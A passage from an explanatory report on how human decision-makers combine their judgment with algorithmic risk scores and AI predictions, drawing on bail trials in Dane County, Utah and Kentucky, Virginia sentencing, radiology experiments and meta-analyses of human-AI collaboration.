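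An agency therefore has to know how the tool's errors relate to the staff's before it can choose a rule, and separate accuracy figures for each do not show this. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves more generally that, without further assumptions about how the predictions are related, every reliable way of combining them amounts to leaving the decision to one party, except perhaps in obvious cases.

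### Why extra information cannot hurt an ideal reader

A caseworker who knew all the rates in the example and reasoned perfectly would always choose the best available rule, which is to act on every group in which the share of frauds exceeds c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN). If false positives and misses have equal weight, this threshold is 50 per cent, and she acts only when she suspects fraud and the tool flags the case. If a miss has 10 times the weight of a false positive, the threshold is 9 per cent, and she follows the tool. At 20 times, it is just under 5 per cent, and she acts if either she suspects fraud or the tool flags the case.

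An ideal reader of the tool's output can't do worse on average than she would without it, because she could always ignore it. The statistician David Blackwell worked out the general theory in the early 1950s. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the output's "marginal value" as the reduction in expected loss when such a reader adds it to what she already knows. This value can be zero but never negative. The guarantee applies to the average over many cases, so the tool may still mislead her about a particular claimant.

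Real readers also combine the information badly, and Amin and colleagues call the resulting loss a behavioural penalty. The tool makes decisions worse when this penalty is larger than the tool's marginal value.

One source of the penalty is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a judge thinks the odds that a man will miss court are 1 to 4, or 20 per cent. She reads that he has missed court before, which doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or 33 per cent. Then she sees a score that is high only because of that missed date. If she treats the score as fresh evidence and doubles the odds again, she reaches 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. If she sets bail when the risk is above 40 per cent, she now sets it for a man she would rightly have released without the score.

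In the model of Amin and colleagues, the harm from double-counting depends on how much of the tool's information the person already has. If the overlap is small, even someone who double-counts benefits from the tool. If it is moderate, the tool helps only if it is strong enough, and otherwise does harm. If it is large, any tool, however good, makes the person's decisions worse, and a sufficiently accurate tool would do better on its own. The overlap could be large in bail hearings, because a judge may already know the PSA's inputs from the file. But the model is theoretical and uses no courtroom data.

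### How far people adjust to an alarm

Psychologists who study alarms and inspection tasks have examined how people use a tool's yes-or-no output. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes the standard account, the contingent criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985. In this model, a person weighs the evidence in a case and acts if it passes a cut-off, which they lower after an alarm and raise when there is no alarm. The overall rates then follow the formulas for advice given above.

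The model also gives the best cut-offs for the person's decision. If both errors are equally bad and the chance that a case is positive is p, the person should act when the evidence is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely in a positive case as in a negative one. For a caseworker at the welfare agency, this ratio is 19 without the tool, about 2.4 after the tool flags a claimant, and about 86 when it doesn't. The caseworker should therefore require evidence about 36 times as strong against an unflagged claimant as against a flagged one.

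In the experiments that Bartlett and McCarley review, people usually move their cut-offs in the right direction but not far enough. Even a partial adjustment can make a reader less likely to catch the tool's misses, so having a person read every file doesn't provide a fully independent second check. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants demanded the most evidence where the software had marked nothing. If the welfare caseworker becomes stricter in the same way, he might catch 35 of the tool's 100 missed frauds instead of 70.

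Bartlett and McCarley ran experiments in which participants decided which colour was more common in images made of blue and orange dots, with or without an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time. They then compared the results with seven possible rules for combining the participant's judgment with the aid's. One rule was to settle every disagreement by tossing a coin. In the welfare agency, this would mean missing 125 frauds and wrongly accusing 1,188 people, both worse than the results from the tool alone. The participants came closest to the two least efficient rules. A later laboratory study, *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, found that people also processed information less efficiently when the aid's cue was wrong.

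The dot task takes seconds and requires no training, so these results may not apply to judges. Radiologists are a closer comparison because they are professionals who read a file and form their own judgment of it.

### Radiologists and a tool better than most of them

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw each X-ray on its own, with an AI system's predicted probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The system's predictions were based only on X-rays, so the history was information that only the radiologists had. Some radiologists read the same cases under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they were less likely to remember them. The researchers judged the diagnoses against the average opinion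 of five specialists.

The AI system had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions and theirs would have had an AUC of 0.88. Seeing the system's predictions narrowed the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the system's by 18 per cent, but didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4 per cent.

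Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The predictions helped when they indicated with high confidence that a disease was absent. They did harm when they were uncertain, and also when the radiologist, working alone, would have been confident that the patient was healthy. An ideal radiologist would have benefited in all these situations, so the radiologists in the study must have been combining the evidence badly.

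To find out how, the researchers fitted this formula:

log(final odds) = b·log(strength of the AI evidence) + d·log(odds from own reading)

An ideal reader has b and d equal to 1 and judges the strength of the AI evidence after allowing for what she already knows. The radiologists had a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88, so they gave the system's evidence far too little weight. In the welfare example, a flag is eight times as likely for a fraudulent claim as for an honest one, so it should multiply the odds of fraud by 8, but a reviewer with a b of 0.26 would multiply them by only 1.7. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on AI recommendations, also found that people gave them too little weight.

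The radiologists sometimes did worse with the tool. The explanation that best fitted the data was that they gave its predictions too little weight and also double-counted evidence, treating the predictions as independent of their own reading although both came from the same X-ray. Too little weight alone can't explain the worse results, because a reader who makes only that mistake moves her estimate in the right direction but not far enough, and any resulting change in her decision is right. When the system gave a middling probability, the radiologists tended to raise their estimates where an ideal reader would have lowered them. Telling them only to trust the tool more might therefore have made some of their diagnoses worse.

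Applying these results to courts calls for caution. Accuracy was measured by agreement with five specialists, because many of these diseases have no definitive test. The estimates are also for the average radiologist, and 48 per cent of the participants did improve with the predictions. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference, which suggests the mistakes did not come from a lack of motivation.

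### When the reviewer checks less

Officials might also stop looking carefully once a tool has given an answer. The radiologists still looked carefully, and took about 4 per cent longer when they had the predictions. But they were taking part in an experiment, and an official with a full caseload might behave differently.

Reviewers who check less because they have a tool's advice do not always make worse decisions. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a reviewer who receives advice, decides how much further checking is worth the effort, and then acts. If the case can have only two true states, such as fraud or no fraud, and the reviewer knows how reliable the tool is, the advice makes up for any reduction in checking on average.

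This guarantee fails when there are three or more possible states. In one of the paper's examples, a treatment greatly helps severely ill patients, slightly helps those at low risk and harms a third group. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to stop testing, even though further tests would have led to better treatment. Benefit claims can have a similar structure, because a wrong claim may be fraud or an honest mistake, and the two call for different responses.

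The guarantee also depends on the reviewer knowing how accurate the tool is. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) studies a user who overestimates the tool's accuracy and so puts too little effort into her own judgment. It concludes that making the manufacturer share liability for the resulting harm can sometimes improve the outcome, partly because it may lead the user to make more effort. Both papers are mathematical models, so neither shows how often officials reduce their effort in practice.

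The effect of human review on errors is hard to measure. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced a tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the tool's positive findings at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. They might have learned that the tool was usually right, or they might have become less careful. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but it is a crude measure of diagnostic accuracy. An agency that knows only how often its staff confirm flags has the same problem. It needs to find out which flags were true, then calculate separate confirmation rates for true and false flags.

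### Is the combination better than its parts?

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well an AI system performed alone and how well the two performed together. Most of the experiments had nothing to do with law. The meta-analysis compares results across tasks using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

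People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own, by 0.23. Both results can hold because a good tool may improve a weak decision-maker's decisions and still leave them worse than the tool's. A finding that officials improved with a tool therefore doesn't show whether they did better than the tool alone.

The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by an average of 0.54. In one experiment, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people with 55 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent. The AI was equally accurate at identifying birds, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that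 people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the tool.

Dane County resembled the bird task in that the unaided judge produced fewer false positives than the tool, but the score did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. An average from laboratory experiments is therefore a poor guide to a particular court. The experiments' results varied so much that even a new laboratory task could produce a result quite different from the average.

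Newer AI systems have not removed the gap. In an update on generative AI covering 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*), people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people and AI together scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong.

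Dividing the work between a person and a tool may be better than having both judge the same case. In the update, experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task had better results, although the researchers warn that other differences between the experiments may explain this. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most patients would be best served by either a radiologist alone or the AI alone. A court that requires a judge to sign every decision can't hand cases over to a tool, but it could show the judge only very high and very low scores and withhold the middling ones, where the radiologists went wrong. However, a judge who knew the policy could infer that a missing score was a middling one.

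## Do judges make fewer mistakes when they see a risk score?

A court can directly test whether risk scores reduce judges' mistakes by showing judges the score in a random selection of cases and withholding it in the rest. Dane County and four counties in Utah have done this. Most other research uses ordinary court records to compare judges' decisions with those of the tool they overrule. This comparison can suggest whether judges should follow the tool more closely, but it cannot show whether seeing the score improves their decisions.

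### What the printout changed in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. A single judge held all the hearings, as a Harvard news report on the study explains. Because the clerks scored every case, the researchers could also see how often the judge agreed with a recommendation without having read it. The counts come from the October 2024 draft by Ben-Michael and colleagues:

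| | Score withheld (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Judge chose a signature bond, tool cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge chose cash bail, tool a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Judge and tool both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge agreed with the tool more often when given the printout. Where the tool recommended cash bail, the judge set it in 43 per cent of cases without the printout and 52 per cent with it. Where the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge's use of cash bail fell from 15 to 11 per cent. The overall share of people facing cash bail hardly changed (25.2 and 25.6 per cent), so the printout mainly changed who faced it. If the tool sorted people better than the judge did, the judge should have made fewer errors with the printout.

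The researchers detected no fall in the number of mistakes when the judge saw the printout. Randomisation let them measure the change in that number, though not the number itself, despite the selective labels problem. Suppose that 70 of every 100 arrestees would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, and that the judge gives one to 60 of those 70 without the printout and 63 with it. False positives then fall from 10 to 7. Nobody can observe the 70, but it is the same in both groups apart from chance, so it cancels out when we subtract: (70 − 63) − (70 − 60) = −3. False negatives can be observed directly, since those people got a signature bond and then offended.

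None of the changes was statistically significant for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The researchers also looked separately at cases where the tool recommended cash bail and cases where it recommended a signature bond. They found no clear sign in either group that the printout helped the judge choose the right recommendations to overrule.

One possible reason is that the printout changed decisions mostly in close cases. PBS Wisconsin described a Dane County hearing in which the prosecutor asked for $300 bail for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and a missed court date. The official called it "a close call" and ordered a signature bond, in line with the PSA. If a careful judge could decide such cases either way, changing the decisions will correct about as many errors as it creates.

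### Would the tool have done better alone?

Judges made the decision at every hearing in the trial, but the tool's recommendations are on record. If the tool recommended cash bail but the judge gave a signature bond, and the person stayed out of trouble, the tool alone would have produced a false positive. If the tool recommended a signature bond but the judge required cash bail, the outcome under a signature bond is unknown, so the researchers calculated a range for the difference between the tool and the judge. The range is narrow enough to be useful because the first kind of disagreement is about twice as common as the second.

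The tool alone would have produced substantially more false positives (needless bail orders) than the judge, without significantly reducing false negatives. For new crimes, the judge's decisions were better if a false positive is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. In the 2024 draft, the corresponding ratio was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crimes. Below these ratios the comparison was inconclusive, and the tool was not shown to be better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. For white arrestees and for women, the comparison on new crimes was inconclusive across that whole range.

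Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the best policy would have been to show the score only when a person had a fairly high score and the violence flag, which would have prevented about one error per 100 cases. Withholding middling scores, as the radiology results seemed to support, would therefore have helped this court very little. In the paper's other comparison, the judge also did better than the open-source language model Llama 3, but that model dates from 2024, is far weaker than current ones, and was given only the PSA's inputs.

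### When bail does not change behaviour

The interim data cover only about 40 per cent of the trial's cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results, which also show a modest shift in decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the score was available and 58 per cent when it was not, with bail of $500 or less accounting for most of the difference. But 28 per cent of people committed a new crime with the score available and 27 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and the measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

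Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA did not sort people well by risk in Dane County. Among those who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended, the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly with the score.

The other explanation is that bail itself had little effect. The researchers estimate that only about 5 per cent of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but behave on cash bail. The other 95 per cent would do the same thing either way. Among people who scored 5, the printout led judges to deny a signature bond to about 13 in every 100. If 5 per cent of those 13 were deterrable, the printout prevented less than one offence per 100 people. An effect that small would be hard to detect in a trial of this size, and even a perfect forecast could not have made it much larger.

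This is a problem for the yardstick of total error costs, which assumes that bail prevents offences. If it rarely does, a better bail decision could not have prevented most of the offences counted as false negatives.

### What a risk score leaves out

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) turns this difficulty into a general criticism of risk scores. A score estimates how likely someone is to offend if the court does nothing, but a judge also needs to know how intervening would change that likelihood.

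The paper sorts people by what they would do under each decision, with the labels "safe", "preventable", "hopeless" and "backlash". Here are two invented groups of 100 arrestees:

| What the person would do | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of trouble either way (safe) | 58 | 50 |
| Offend only on a signature bond (preventable) | 30 | 5 |
| Offend either way (hopeless) | 10 | 35 |
| Offend only if the court sets cash bail (backlash) | 2 | 10 |

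If released on a signature bond, 40 people in group A and 40 in group B would offend, so a perfectly calibrated tool gives everyone the same score and recommendation. With cash bail, 12 people in group A and 45 in group B would offend. Cash bail prevents 28 offences in group A and causes 5 in group B, perhaps because people who cannot pay lose their jobs while in jail.

Call the cost of a bail order k, measured so that one new offence costs 1. Cash bail lowers the expected loss if:

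share preventable − share backlash > k

People who would offend either way don't affect this condition, although they raise the risk score. Nobody can tell which type a particular man is, since he gets only one decision. But researchers can estimate the difference between the two shares by comparing similar people who did and did not face cash bail. A triage score would be based on that comparison. The paper sets out the mathematics for evaluating such a score but does not provide one that a court could use.

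### Utah, where the tool was more lenient than the judges

The same paper applies its method to 9,855 first arrests from the Utah trial. The judges made the first bail decision from the file, without a hearing or any statement from the defendant or a lawyer. They logged into an online system and read the charges and an officer's affidavit, usually a paragraph or two long, and could search for the person's criminal history themselves. The trial randomly assigned people rather than cases, so if a person's score was shown after one arrest, it would also be shown after the next.

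The Utah judges were much stricter than the tool. In 52.7 per cent of cases without the score, they set cash bail where the tool would have recommended release. With the score, they did so in 46.1 per cent of cases, and the share of people they released without cash bail rose from about 18 to 24 per cent. In Dane County the tool was stricter than the judge, and seeing its printout did not change the judge's overall use of cash bail.

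The tool picked up some differences in risk. Among people given cash bail by a judge who had not seen the score, 14.0 per cent of those the tool would have released had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 23.1 per cent of the others. The judges' decisions were also associated with some differences in risk. Among people the tool would have released, the rate was 9.8 per cent for those the judge released and 14.0 per cent for those given cash bail. These figures may reflect the effect of bail itself as well as the judge's forecast, so they cannot show whether the judge or the tool predicted better.

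Imai and colleagues found that whether it was worth showing the score depends on how harmful one thinks bail is. They varied the assumed harm of a bail order, the assumed harm of a crime committed after bail, and the regret a judge should feel about a decision that proved unnecessary. The more harmful they assumed a bail order to be, the more combinations of these values favoured showing the score. When they assumed it did little harm, the data were inconclusive or favoured the unaided judge. This makes sense because the score led to more releases in Utah. People who think bail does great harm will welcome that, though those who worry mainly about crime may not.

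The comparison between judges with and without the score is fairly secure because it rests on randomisation. The paper's estimates of what an ideal policy would do also depend on the assumption that the researchers know everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the arrestee's later behaviour. This is more believable because the judges reviewed paper files instead of holding live hearings, and the researchers obtained those files and used a language model to turn the affidavits into statistical controls. The trial left out people with out-of-state records that Utah's software could not read, so its results may not hold for them.

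### The overrides of a whole city's judges

Neither trial provides much evidence about differences between judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines those differences in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first to adopt a pretrial tool. All the judges there saw the tool's recommendations, and they often overruled them for both low-risk and high-risk defendants.

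A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them miss court, so comparing raw misconduct rates would mostly show which judges were lenient. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70 people in every 100, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 70 with the lowest risk scores. Some of those 70 were in jail, so the researchers used data on people released by more lenient judges to estimate how they would have behaved, much as Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York.

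At the same release rates, misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the tool, an increase equal to 15 per cent of the average rate. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool, while the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent made overrides no better than random ones. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the published version and add that the overrides by the top 10 per cent were fairer as well as more accurate.

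The better judges overruled the tool about as often as the others did, for defendants who looked similar on paper, and were no more or less lenient. They had similar lengths of experience, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information outside the record. To test this, the researchers trained a second algorithm to imitate each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges did better than their imitation, which suggests that they had learned something useful outside the record, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so whatever they added to the recorded facts was mostly noise.

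Some of that noise is identifiable. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release, they jailed more low-risk defendants, but misconduct did not measurably fall. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race than the better judges did. The better judges cared more about mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail, and they more often ordered treatment or counselling instead of setting money bail.

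These results depend on the estimates for jailed defendants and on the assumption that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. The assumption is more plausible in this city because the law requires judges to consider nothing else. The results also held for different definitions of misconduct and for separate groups by age, race and charge. But every judge in the study had the tool, so the results don't show how they would have decided without it, and the weaker judges might have done even worse.

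The figure of 90 per cent is compatible with Rambachan's finding that at least 20 per cent of New York judges made systematic mistakes, because the two tests differ. Rambachan allowed for judges having unusual values and private information, whereas Angelova and colleagues took the legal goal as given and asked whether the judge met it better than the tool. A judge can therefore pass Rambachan's test and still do worse than the tool.

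### How the same judge can beat a tool and lose to it

Dane County's judge did better than the tool, and most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse. Part of the explanation may be the rule of comparison. Take the invented tool that sorted 1,000 people into low, middle and high bands, and add a judge who jails 200 people, 80 of whom would have missed court:

| | Jailed | False positives | False negatives | Total errors |
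|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 200 | 120 | 160 | 280 |
| Tool, jailing the middle and high bands | 500 | 310 | 50 | 360 |
| Tool, jailing only the high band | 200 | 100 | 140 | 240 |

For the same judge and the same scores, whether the judge or the tool makes fewer errors depends on the tool's threshold. With the county's threshold, which flags the middle and high bands, the judge makes fewer errors. With a threshold adjusted to match the judge's release rate, the tool makes fewer. The first result matters to a county considering whether to follow the recommendations as they stand, and the second to a county that can change the threshold.

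The Dane County comparison was of the first kind. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of the interim cases, and the judge set it in 25 per cent. James Greiner, one of the authors, told Harvard's news service that the algorithm seemed to have been "set to be too harsh", and that the county could correct this by recalibrating it. But recalibration may help less than he suggests. If defendants with high scores behaved almost the same as those with low scores, as the final results suggest for missed court dates, a new threshold would reduce needless bail orders without making the tool much better at choosing whom to detain.

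The mid-Atlantic city also used a different tool, which may have sorted people better. The study there counted any misconduct as one outcome, while the Dane County researchers analysed missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes separately. A Dane County judge heard from both sides' lawyers, but a Utah judge had little information beyond the file. The interim Dane County data come from one judge. If one judge in ten can beat a tool, this judge may have been one of them.

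### Virginia's sentencing scores

Sentencing depends less on forecasts than bail does, so a risk score should influence it less. In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines to divert low-risk nonviolent offenders from jail or prison and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied the results in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*.

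They first compared offenders just above and just below a cut-off, who were almost identical except for the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders who narrowly qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Judges paid attention to the recommendation, although they diverted fewer than half of the people the guidelines recommended for diversion.

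To find the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders the scores covered with those they didn't, before and after the change. Total incarceration stayed about the same for nonviolent offenders, but high scorers got longer sentences and low scorers got shorter ones. If the scores had improved judges' forecasts, this shift should have reduced reoffending, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did. The version they published in 2024 also reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

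Age explains part of this. Young offenders have high scores because youth is one of the best predictors of crime, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency. After Virginia introduced the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. If judges had always followed the recommendations, it would have risen by 15 points. Many judges may have known the risk but thought a 19-year-old less to blame, which is the omitted payoff problem again. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier studies, including the New York simulations of Kleinberg and colleagues, overestimated judges' errors for this reason. That objection applies less to the study by Angelova and colleagues, whose results held within age groups.

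The scores also contained limited information. Even under ideal conditions, predictions explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending. The researchers considered whether prison might have made high-risk offenders more likely to reoffend, cancelling any benefit, but found that prison reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

The effect on sentences faded. Over time, judges appeared to use the scores less, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that the judges did not find them useful. By contrast, the radiologists in the hospital study rejected fewer of their tool's positive findings by the second year. A short trial might therefore overestimate or underestimate a tool's long-run influence, depending on what officials learn from using it.

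### Would closer adherence help?

In many courts, judges depart so often from recommendations of release that the tool has little chance to reduce detention. New York City's Release Assessment predicts only whether someone will return to court, in keeping with the state's bail law. According to the Data Collaborative for Justice (2025), a research centre at John Jay College, it recommended release without conditions for 88 per cent of people from 2021 to 2023. The gap between its recommendations and the judges' decisions was widest for violent felonies:

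| Charge | Tool recommended release | Judges granted it | Judges followed a release recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 30% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% | 51% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 78% | 83% |

The last column comes from Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds*, a news report on the same research, which covered 251,917 arraignments. It also reports that in nonviolent felony cases, judges followed release recommendations 72 per cent of the time in the Bronx and about 40 per cent in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. Everyone gets a score from the same formula, but the result still depends a good deal on where the arrest took place.

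Judges' departures from the tool's recommendations also varied by race. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* reports that, when the tool recommended release in a violent felony case, judges released 26 per cent of black defendants, 32 per cent of Hispanic defendants and 43 per cent of white defendants. The researchers link the gap to judges giving too much weight to some risk factors the tool had already counted, such as criminal history and living situation, which resembles the double-counting by radiologists.

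But an override is not necessarily an error, because the tool does not account for the danger of a new crime or the strength of the evidence. These figures show how often judges and the tool disagreed, but not how the people whom judges refused to release would have behaved.

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research institute RAND, comes closer to answering that question. It found that 15 per cent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 per cent of the time, and 22 per cent followed them more than 70 per cent of the time. The judges who followed them most released over three times as many defendants as those who followed them least. Yet reoffending rates among all the defendants assigned to the two groups of judges did not differ, and racial disparities in detention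 were smaller where judges followed the tool more.

By these figures, many of the strict judges' detentions were false positives. Anwar and colleagues conclude that those judges could release more people without harming public safety. The evidence supports this, but judges who follow the tool may also differ in other ways. For example, they might order treatment more often, as the better judges did in the mid-Atlantic city, and a strict judge who began to follow the tool wouldn't necessarily order more treatment too.

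In Dane County, following the tool more closely would have had the opposite effect on false positives, because the tool recommended cash bail more often than the judge set it. Before a county encourages its judges to follow a tool, it should check whether the tool or the judges are stricter. If the judges are stricter, following the tool mostly means more releases, and the main risk is more false negatives. If the tool is stricter, following it is likely to put more people in jail because they can't afford bail.

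Pooling many studies has not produced a firmer answer. In a 2019 meta-analysis of risk tools in pretrial and sentencing decisions, Jodi Viljoen and colleagues found that adopting a tool was associated with slightly less detention and reoffending. Once they excluded the studies with a high risk of bias, neither reduction was statistically significant. Such bias is hard to avoid without randomisation. A court that adopts a tool may also change its bail rules or hire pretrial staff in the same year, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effects from those of the other changes.

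## Why do officials follow the tool in some cases and overrule it in others?

A county that wants its judges to follow a tool more or less closely has to know why they follow or overrule it now. A judge may think the score is wrong, fear blame if a release goes badly, have no time to read anything but the score, or have a goal that the tool doesn't measure. These reasons call for different remedies. Better accuracy figures might persuade a judge who distrusts the tool, but they won't reassure one who is worried about the next election.

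### Beliefs about accuracy

People can follow a tool's output even when available evidence shows that it is wrong, which is called automation bias. They can also discount its output even when it is more accurate than their own judgment, which is called algorithm aversion. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments with mixed results. In some, people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, although it still forecast better than the human alternative. In others, lay people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than equivalent advice from a person.

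Court records rarely show whether a judge relied too much on a tool or was too averse to it. When Dane County's judge did not see the PSA's recommendations, the judge's decisions still matched about 70 per cent of them, so a judge who follows a recommendation may simply have reached the same view. An override is a sign of aversion only if the tool forecasts that kind of case better than the judge does, and few courts know whether it does.

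It matters most whether people catch the tool's worst outputs, but an experiment and a field study found opposite results. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024) in which human monitors were less likely to step in when a recommendation was among the least accurate. They also cite a field study in which child-protection hotline workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The results may differ because hotline workers know things about a family that the score leaves out, while participants in an experiment often have no other information.

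Lee and colleagues also ran a large field experiment in university admissions. In the 2021–22 cycle, a highly selective American university gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, based on the predicted chance of admission. The researchers built two models by the same method, training one on a single year of past applicants and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 73 per cent of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. They did not know which model had produced it, and the display did not show how uncertain the score was.

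If the officers had deferred to the score, applicants should have been admitted more often when officers saw the higher of the two scores. Their chance of admission rose by only 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the effect did not grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened.

This is limited evidence against strong automation bias. Only about 4 per cent of the applicants with conflicting scores got in, so an effect of one percentage point, which the data can't rule out, would be a quarter of that rate. The experiment also doesn't show whether the officers ignored the scores altogether or used them but discounted small differences. The result may not apply to courts, because the university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, whereas many courts give judges an explicit recommendation.

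Officials' trust in a score can also depend on who prepares it. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban criminal courts in the United States. Judges were more sceptical of the scores in the court where they hardly knew the pretrial officers who calculated them.

Officials' beliefs about a tool's accuracy probably don't fully explain whether they follow it. In a 2019 national survey that Esthappan cites, 63 per cent of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, but 79 per cent said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. The two questions aren't quite the same, but the gap suggests that some judges follow recommendations based on scores they doubt.

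### Kentucky adds a recommendation

Researchers can tell whether a recommendation influences judges apart from the forecast behind it only if a court changes one and keeps the other, as Kentucky did in June 2011. Before then, a pretrial officer interviewed each arrested person, added up points from a checklist and telephoned a judge within 24 hours. A total of 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The judge could hear the level but not the points, and decided in a few minutes.

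The new law did not change the scoring, but it recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed only had to give the officer a reason, and "flight risk" was enough. The recommendation gave judges no information about risk beyond the risk level, so if recommendations affect decisions only through the information they contain, this one should have had no effect.

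*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examined about 131,000 Kentucky cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The share of people at low or moderate risk who were released without money bail rose 15 percentage points from a base of 31 per cent. The share did not rise similarly among people at high risk, who got no recommendation.

The recommendation does not account for all of that increase. Officers could leave the risk level out of the call before June 2011 but had to mention it afterwards, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright therefore compared people just above and below the cut-off. Someone who scored 13 got the recommendation and someone who scored 14 did not, though their risks were almost the same. Before the law, people just below the cut-off got lenient bail 6.5 percentage points more often than those just above it. Afterwards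 the gap was 12.7 percentage points. It had grown by 6.2 points, or about 40 per cent of the 16 per cent rate for people who scored 14.

Some judges had not been hearing the risk level before the law, and Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk to help correct for this. People on both sides of that boundary got the same recommendation, so any gap in leniency there should come from the level alone. The gap was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already been using the level in about 80 per cent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 per cent, Albright estimates that the recommendation by itself increased lenient bail by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the cut-off.

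Leniency also rose by about 15 points for people who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors. Any judge could already see that these people were low-risk, so the new law can hardly have changed the forecast of their risk.

Two studies that Albright cites also suggest that recommendations influence decisions. In one, releases from American immigration detention fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its tool, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time. The other used arithmetic mistakes in sentencing guidelines and found that recommendations that were accidentally too high or too low still affected sentences, even though judges were free to ignore them.

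### Making some mistakes cheaper

Albright's explanation is that judges try to avoid blame. A bad release is usually the only mistake that anyone can see, but a judge who followed a recommendation can say afterwards that the legislature advised it, and so receives less blame for a mistake that is just as bad for the victim.

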